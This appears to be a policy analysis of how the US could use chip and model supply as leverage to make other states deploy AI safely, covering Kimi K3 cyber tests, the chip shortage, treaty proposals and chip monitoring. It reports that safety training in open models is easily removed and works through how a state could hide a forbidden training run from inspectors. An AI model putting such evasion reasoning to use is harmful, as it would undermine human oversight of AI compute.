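Most of these systems replace one kind of American supply with another. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

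That shift still reduces the patron's leverage. A ministry that runs an open model on its own Nvidia chips cannot lose the model in one evening, the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. It still depends on American supply, but a cut-off would take longer to hurt it and would do less harm.

### Why few states can build their own frontier model

The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the compute for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continues. A newcomer would need experienced researchers as well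 as money, and the leading laboratories pay such researchers very well.

Governments that train their own models therefore end up with much smaller ones. About two-thirds of the national models built from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model did so better than one of Meta's models.

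Woodward and Rogoyski think that a state starting with little should aim to run other people's models on machines it controls. They estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. For most governments, the value of hedging therefore depends on how good the open models are.

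### How good a substitute is Kimi K3?

Two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, tried to answer this for cyber skills, which had worried Washington in June. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights.

In one test, ExploitBench, each model had to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In the other, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

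| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws it used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

A foreign defender who lost access to Mythos 5 in June and switched to Kimi K3 would have been much worse off. In testing, Kimi K3 could find its way through a weak network but could not turn any of the 41 flaws into the most serious kind of attack. An office that used Fable 5 to summarise documents might have noticed little difference after switching to Kimi K3, but the test measured only cyber skills, so it cannot confirm this.

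The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these scores suggest. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier for every model.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions against using these figures to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos and a rival made in April 2026.

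Moonshot has since produced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model outscored every other open model on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In early December it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Other Artificial Analysis tests suggested that Chinese open models might be weaker than estimated (*Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn*, VnExpress, 2026).

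However, a client's distance from the frontier can matter less for safety than what its substitute model can do. A government can carelessly automate a power grid or pick targets with too little human review without having the world's best model. Losing access to the best model might even make such a project more dangerous if the government goes ahead with a less reliable one.

### The chip shortage

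A client can download a model for free, but it needs chips to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips. Chips became harder to get in 2026, which strengthened the United States' position.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains the chip shortage. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and three companies make most of the memory that goes with them. All four invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024 because earlier booms had ended in heavy losses. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so they could not respond quickly when demand for AI soared. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce.

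The shortage raises L, because a client that loses its place in the queue may not find another seller at any price. It also makes the patron's threat more credible. In an earlier example, a client ignored the threat of a complete cut-off because the patron would have lost 6 to prevent harm worth 4. If the seller can immediately sell the refused chips to someone else, the patron's loss might fall to 2, and the client has to take the threat seriously. Similarly, when uncertainty over American rules stalled Nvidia's sales of an older chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered.

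Scarcity also gives the United States more reasons unrelated to safety to refuse chip exports, since every chip it exports is one an American company cannot buy. CNAS itself recommends sending fewer chips to China and plenty to allies. A client has less reason to give up a risky deployment to keep its chip supply if it expects to lose the chips to a richer American buyer anyway.

Most clients cannot yet escape their dependence by switching to Chinese chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that the United States and its partners dominate semiconductors. They also report that China's leading AI developers repeatedly complain of too little compute at home, so China has few chips to spare for other countries. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, rates China's offer more highly and argues that the June order will push European and Asian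 buyers towards its open models and cheap chips. His argument is stronger for the models, because other countries can copy them at no extra cost to China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a better case that chips will lose their importance. Smugglers get around the controls, developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, and small models are good enough for many purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a client that received no new chips for two years could by the end train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. The client could therefore keep improving its models during the cut-off, though it would still be far behind the frontier.

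### China as a patron

By mid-2026, six countries had built national AI projects on Chinese models, which had been largely absent from such projects before 2025. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE had used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan had built its model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI, according to CNAS. The UAE used Qwen even though the Emirati company G42 had cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers to please Washington.

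China would find it hard to restrain these clients through the open models they already have, because nobody can recall published weights or see what a government does with its copy. In the earlier model, both p and L are therefore close to zero for that copy. Users can also often easily undo the training that makes an open model refuse harmful requests, according to UK AISI.

A developer can exercise some restraint before it releases a model. Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). This limit applies to every user at once, which no threat to an individual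 client could achieve. But it is modest, since the new model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict AI tools that search for flaws in other people's programs. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. These reasons are at least partly about safety, and they concern what the technology can do as well as who receives it. But export rules cannot recall weights that are already public, so the draft would give Beijing more control over future models than over Kimi K3.

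China has stronger leverage over robots and self-driving vehicles. Goujon and colleagues describe its hold on the critical raw materials, magnets and batteries that their makers need. A client that builds its factories around Chinese robots could face the same pressure from Beijing that chip buyers face from Washington. There is no record so far of China using that position to make a client deploy AI more carefully.

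The US government may also try to restrict the Chinese alternative. After reports in July that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to oppose the limits. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to store their own copies of the model weights, since a government can close a download site as easily as it can switch off a hosted model.

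### How long the leverage will last

Forecasts for chips run to years, and those for models run to months.

| Supply | Who makes the forecast | Forecast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, quoted by CNAS | Supply will not meet demand until 2027 | TSMC's factories are full, and new ones take years |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, quoted by CNAS | The shortage could continue until 2030 | CNAS points to low investment in 2023 and 2024 and slow construction |
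| National data centres | CNAS | In the near term, hardly any outside China will be free of American technology | American firms supply almost every layer |
| Chips as a chokepoint | Chatham House | Already weakening | Smuggling, more efficient methods and useful small models |

The most specific forecast about models, made in June in the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), is that an openly available equivalent of Mythos will appear within a year. It relies on researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. A Mozilla report put the lag at about four months (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Such forecasts assume that developers will keep publishing everything they can build, but Moonshot's filtering suggests they may hold back the most dangerous skills.

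The chip makers have a commercial interest in predicting strong demand, but their order books and factory construction times support the prediction. Even after the shortage ends, most states will need American-designed chips unless China can make enough good ones to export. Leverage from chips will therefore probably last until about 2030, and it will be strongest over clients that want to keep growing.

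Leverage from models is briefer, but it renews as long as American laboratories stay ahead, because a client that loses access is always some months behind. A cyber defender may find that delay intolerable, but most other clients can wait. If a patron cuts off model access to stop an ordinary civilian deployment, it may have only about half a year before the client can run a comparable model on its own chips, where no supplier can monitor it.

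## Proposals to make chip supply depend on safety

American leverage over chip buyers will probably last until about 2030, but Washington has so far used it mostly to keep chips from China. Several researchers have proposed using that leverage to make buyers handle AI more safely. Their plans borrow from nuclear cooperation agreements, and all of them require finding out what a buyer is doing with its chips, which is the hardest part.

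### Chips for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI in *Chips for Peace*. The suppliers would be the United States and its democratic allies, which together account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

Each member would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, so that every frontier system developed or deployed there met common safety standards, and to coordinate its export controls with other members to keep high-risk AI from non-members. The members that gained most from AI would also promise to share the benefits, for example through cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models.

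A central body would send inspectors, and members would review one another, as governments do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would use their intelligence services too. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

Shared benefits would give members more to lose. But O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. That is a good reason to share benefits that suppliers must keep providing, such as access to a hosted model.

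The plan would miss many risky deployments. It covers only models that could contribute to large-scale catastrophe and leaves the rest to national policy, so a ministry that carelessly let an ordinary model run its power grid would not break the plan's rules. O'Keefe concedes that the plan works best when private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. In the UAE, the chairman of the leading AI company is also the national security adviser, so the government would largely be regulating itself.

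### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a treaty under which an International AI Agency would set safety standards and audit compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards. A state that failed to meet them could not build up a large stock of chips until it complied.

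Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. Chip makers and the largest buyers would first report every transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then check the registry at random. In the third phase, manufacturers would add security features to the chips themselves. In the fourth, members would begin refusing chips to states outside the safety system. The first three phases would also help to enforce today's export controls, so the United States could carry them out for its own purposes without ever making chip supply depend on safety.

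He also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models at shared sites. He bases this on the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners joined in three tiers according to what they paid. The AI partners would restrain one another by deciding together which models to train. In principle, the chips could enforce this by blocking any large training run until every partner had approved it cryptographically, but nobody has built a prototype.

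*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" would include chips with a tamper-proof limit on training. The chips would block larger runs, so buyers would not have to promise to stay below the limit.

Proposals for bilateral deals have been less ambitious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed chip controls as leverage for such deals. CNAS (2025) recommended partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that included security measures, but the stated purpose was to stop the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute. A bilateral deal could also require safety tests, if the United States could check that the buyer carried them out.

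### What a supplier can find out

The supplier's first source of information is its own sales records, which name the buyer but may not show who uses the chips. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has started asking each "neocloud", a firm that buys chips to rent them out, who its customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Those lists could expose a Chinese customer, but they do not describe what any customer plans to run.

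Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments could start doing this immediately, given access to the buildings. Inspectors who may also interview staff and read logs can learn something about how the chips are used. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept "periodic" audits as one way to track exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows the date can move the evidence beforehand.

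Cloud companies know more because, for billing, they already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But its operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The method also fails if the client owns the data centre and keeps its records private.

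A location check sends a coded challenge to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server that sent the challenge. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer from the approved place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China.

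On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date. It says the software tracks power, temperature, errors and how hard each chip is working. The software also checks for tampering with a chip's configuration, but only on the two newest generations of chips. It can only read data, and Nvidia has said that it contains no kill switch, according to Wccftech.

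| Source of information | Status in December 2026 | What it reveals about location | What it reveals about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and customer lists | In use | The buyer's stated site | Who plans to rent chips, and how many |
| Site inspections | In use, but occasional | Which chips are there that day | Little without access to staff and logs |
| Cloud companies' records | In use for billing | The data centre | How much each customer uses, and sometimes whether it is training a model |
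| Location checks | Early rollout | The country, or a smaller area | Nothing |
| Monitoring software | Available, and soon compulsory for some clouds | Where the enrolled chips are | How hard the chips are working |
| Secure areas inside chips | On sale, but suited to small jobs | Can support location checks | Could prove that a particular test ran on a particular model |
| Meters and licences built into chips | Designs without working prototypes | Could confirm it | Could count operations and stop a run |

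Most of the methods that work today show where chips are, while methods for showing what they are doing are mostly unfinished. This partly reflects what governments have asked for. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, who helped write the Chip Security Act, originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting. The draft CSIS analysed in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* avoided mandatory kill switches and left closer monitoring for a later study. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a way to detect whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

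The industry's doubts about location checks look weak. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The US government may therefore soon be legally required to track exported chips, though it would still have no way to tell what they are running.

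### A deal for 50,000 chips

Suppose the United States sells another state 50,000 H100 chips. In return, the buyer promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless the model passes agreed safety tests. Belfield writes that this threshold had emerged as a standard for closer scrutiny.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but training never achieves all of that. If it achieves 40 per cent, a run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours. The state could finish it in 58 days using all 50,000 chips.

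A state that did this openly would be easy to suspect, because the monitoring software and the electricity meters would both show tens of thousands of chips under heavy load for two months. But the state could say that the chips were running a popular chatbot or a climate model, and neither source of data could disprove this.

Inspectors would then need what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The state would declare how every chip had been used, and inspectors would check samples, for instance by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to account for enough of the chips' time that too little remains for a forbidden run. The 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run needs 16 per cent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 84 per cent to rule out a run within a year. Even if they accounted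 for 90 per cent every year, the state could use the other 10 per cent to finish the run in about 19 months.

That slow run would be less useful to the state, because the model might be out of date by the end. A bigger obstacle for the inspectors is that nobody has built a trusted data centre. Until someone does, the inspectors would probably learn of a breach from an employee, as the United States did in Taiwan, or when the state released its model. By then it would be too late to prevent the training, though they could still prevent a deployment if they found out before the release.

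The state could also do something dangerous without breaking its promise. Ansari reports that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. If the state downloaded an open-weight model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, its chips could take under 14 hours to adapt the model for choosing military targets. The condition limits training, so it would not stop the state from deploying the adapted model. A condition on deployment would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but that cannot work for weights that are already public.

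### What the supplier could withhold

If the inspectors do prove a breach, the fastest penalty is to cut off hosted models and rented compute, which a supplier can do in hours. But a state with 50,000 chips of its own would need these less than most clients do.

Refusing to supply a state with new chips would hurt it more over time. Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile AI chips, because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months. A refusal would therefore do great harm to a state that wanted to compete at the frontier, but little to one that only wanted to keep running its current systems.

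Withholding repairs would work slowly. If, for illustration, a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the state would still have about 36,000 after three years and could repeat the forbidden run in 80 days instead of 58. Withholding software updates could increase the risk, because the state might keep running a dangerous system without the latest security fixes.

None of these penalties would switch off the chips the state already has. A scheme called offline licensing could come close by slowing a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. At that speed, the 58-day run would take about 16 years. But Ansari cites an estimate that such devices need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034, when much of the leverage that could persuade buyers to accept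 them may be gone.

The supplier can avoid much of this problem by renting out the chips instead of selling them, and its records would then help inspectors find a breach. The client would give up some independence, so it would probably want more compute or a lower price in return.

### One patron or several

Cha argues that committees dilute a great power's control, which favours separate deals between the United States and each buyer. The available technology also favours separate deals. Ansari judges that export controls and location checks suit two-way agreements, whereas a treaty with many members would depend on chip meters and other devices still in development. Separate deals would also let Washington ask for more inspections from buyers it trusted less.

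The best argument for a group is that the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs the leading chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Taiwan and South Korea, two of Cha's original clients, now have considerable leverage over the United States, their patron. A chip buyer could hold out for as long as another supplier was willing to sell, as South Korea did over its reprocessing plant.

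The group could be small. Belfield points out that each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Congress already recognises that it needs some of these countries. The MATCH Act, which it plans to attach to the defence bill, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give partners 150 days to align their own controls.

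Whether a group is stronger than a single patron depends heavily on how the group makes decisions. Suppose inspectors have proved a breach, and a complete cut-off would do the client 10 units of harm. If the United States acts alone, other suppliers replace half of what it withholds, so the harm is only 5 units. Now suppose each of five supplier countries has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a cut-off, whatever the others do.

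| Who decides | Chance of a cut-off | Client's loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 80% | 5 | 4.0 |
| Five suppliers, all of whom must agree | 33% | 10 | 3.3 |
| Five suppliers, by majority | 94% | 10 | 9.4 |

The group is weaker than the United States alone if every member has a veto, as Cha would expect, but more than twice as strong if a majority can decide. Real allies would influence one another's votes, so the gap might be smaller. Under majority rule, the United States would have to accept that the others could outvote it, which may be the hardest term to negotiate.

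Joint rules would also look less arbitrary. The United States put Brazil on its licence list in November 2026 without stating a reason, and a buyer treated that way can easily believe the real purpose is commercial. An agreement with published standards and outside inspectors gives buyers less reason to think so. This matters most for any device that could disable chips remotely, since few governments would give Washington alone that power over their data centres. Ansari describes a proposal to require approval from a majority of several governments.

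Some evidence suggests that the United States could bring unlikely partners together. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But signing a framework is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

In a sensible compromise, the five supplier countries would agree on the safety tests, the inspectors and the majority vote, and each buyer would then sign its own supply deal. Washington could still negotiate quickly with one buyer at a time, but that buyer could not get easier terms from another supplier.

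### Asking others to do what the patron does not

The United States has no federal law that requires safety tests for frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government that received 50,000 chips could reasonably ask why it should test its models when American companies do not have to.

One reply is that a patron's leverage does not depend on fairness, because a client that needs the supply may accept a double standard. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons while it stopped Taiwan and South Korea from building any, and South Korea gave up its plant even though Japan could buy a larger one.

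That reply works better when the supplier can easily check compliance. The United States could see whether South Korea had bought a plant, but safety testing depends on careful work by the client's engineers, which inspectors will only sample. A client that thinks the rule is a trick to hold back competitors is likely to do the minimum. The double standard would also make it harder to recruit other suppliers. Belfield expects critics to say that a chip treaty, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not.

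A contract is also hard to write, because it has to specify which tests a model must pass, and the United States has no binding standard to copy into it. O'Keefe and Belfield therefore both want the supplier countries to regulate their own developers as part of the bargain.

Washington could tie chip supply to safety testing before Congress passes a law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests American frontier models by agreement with their developers. A supply deal could require the same tests for any large model trained in the buyer's country, including models that American companies train there. The buyer would at least know that its American competitors there had to follow the same rule.
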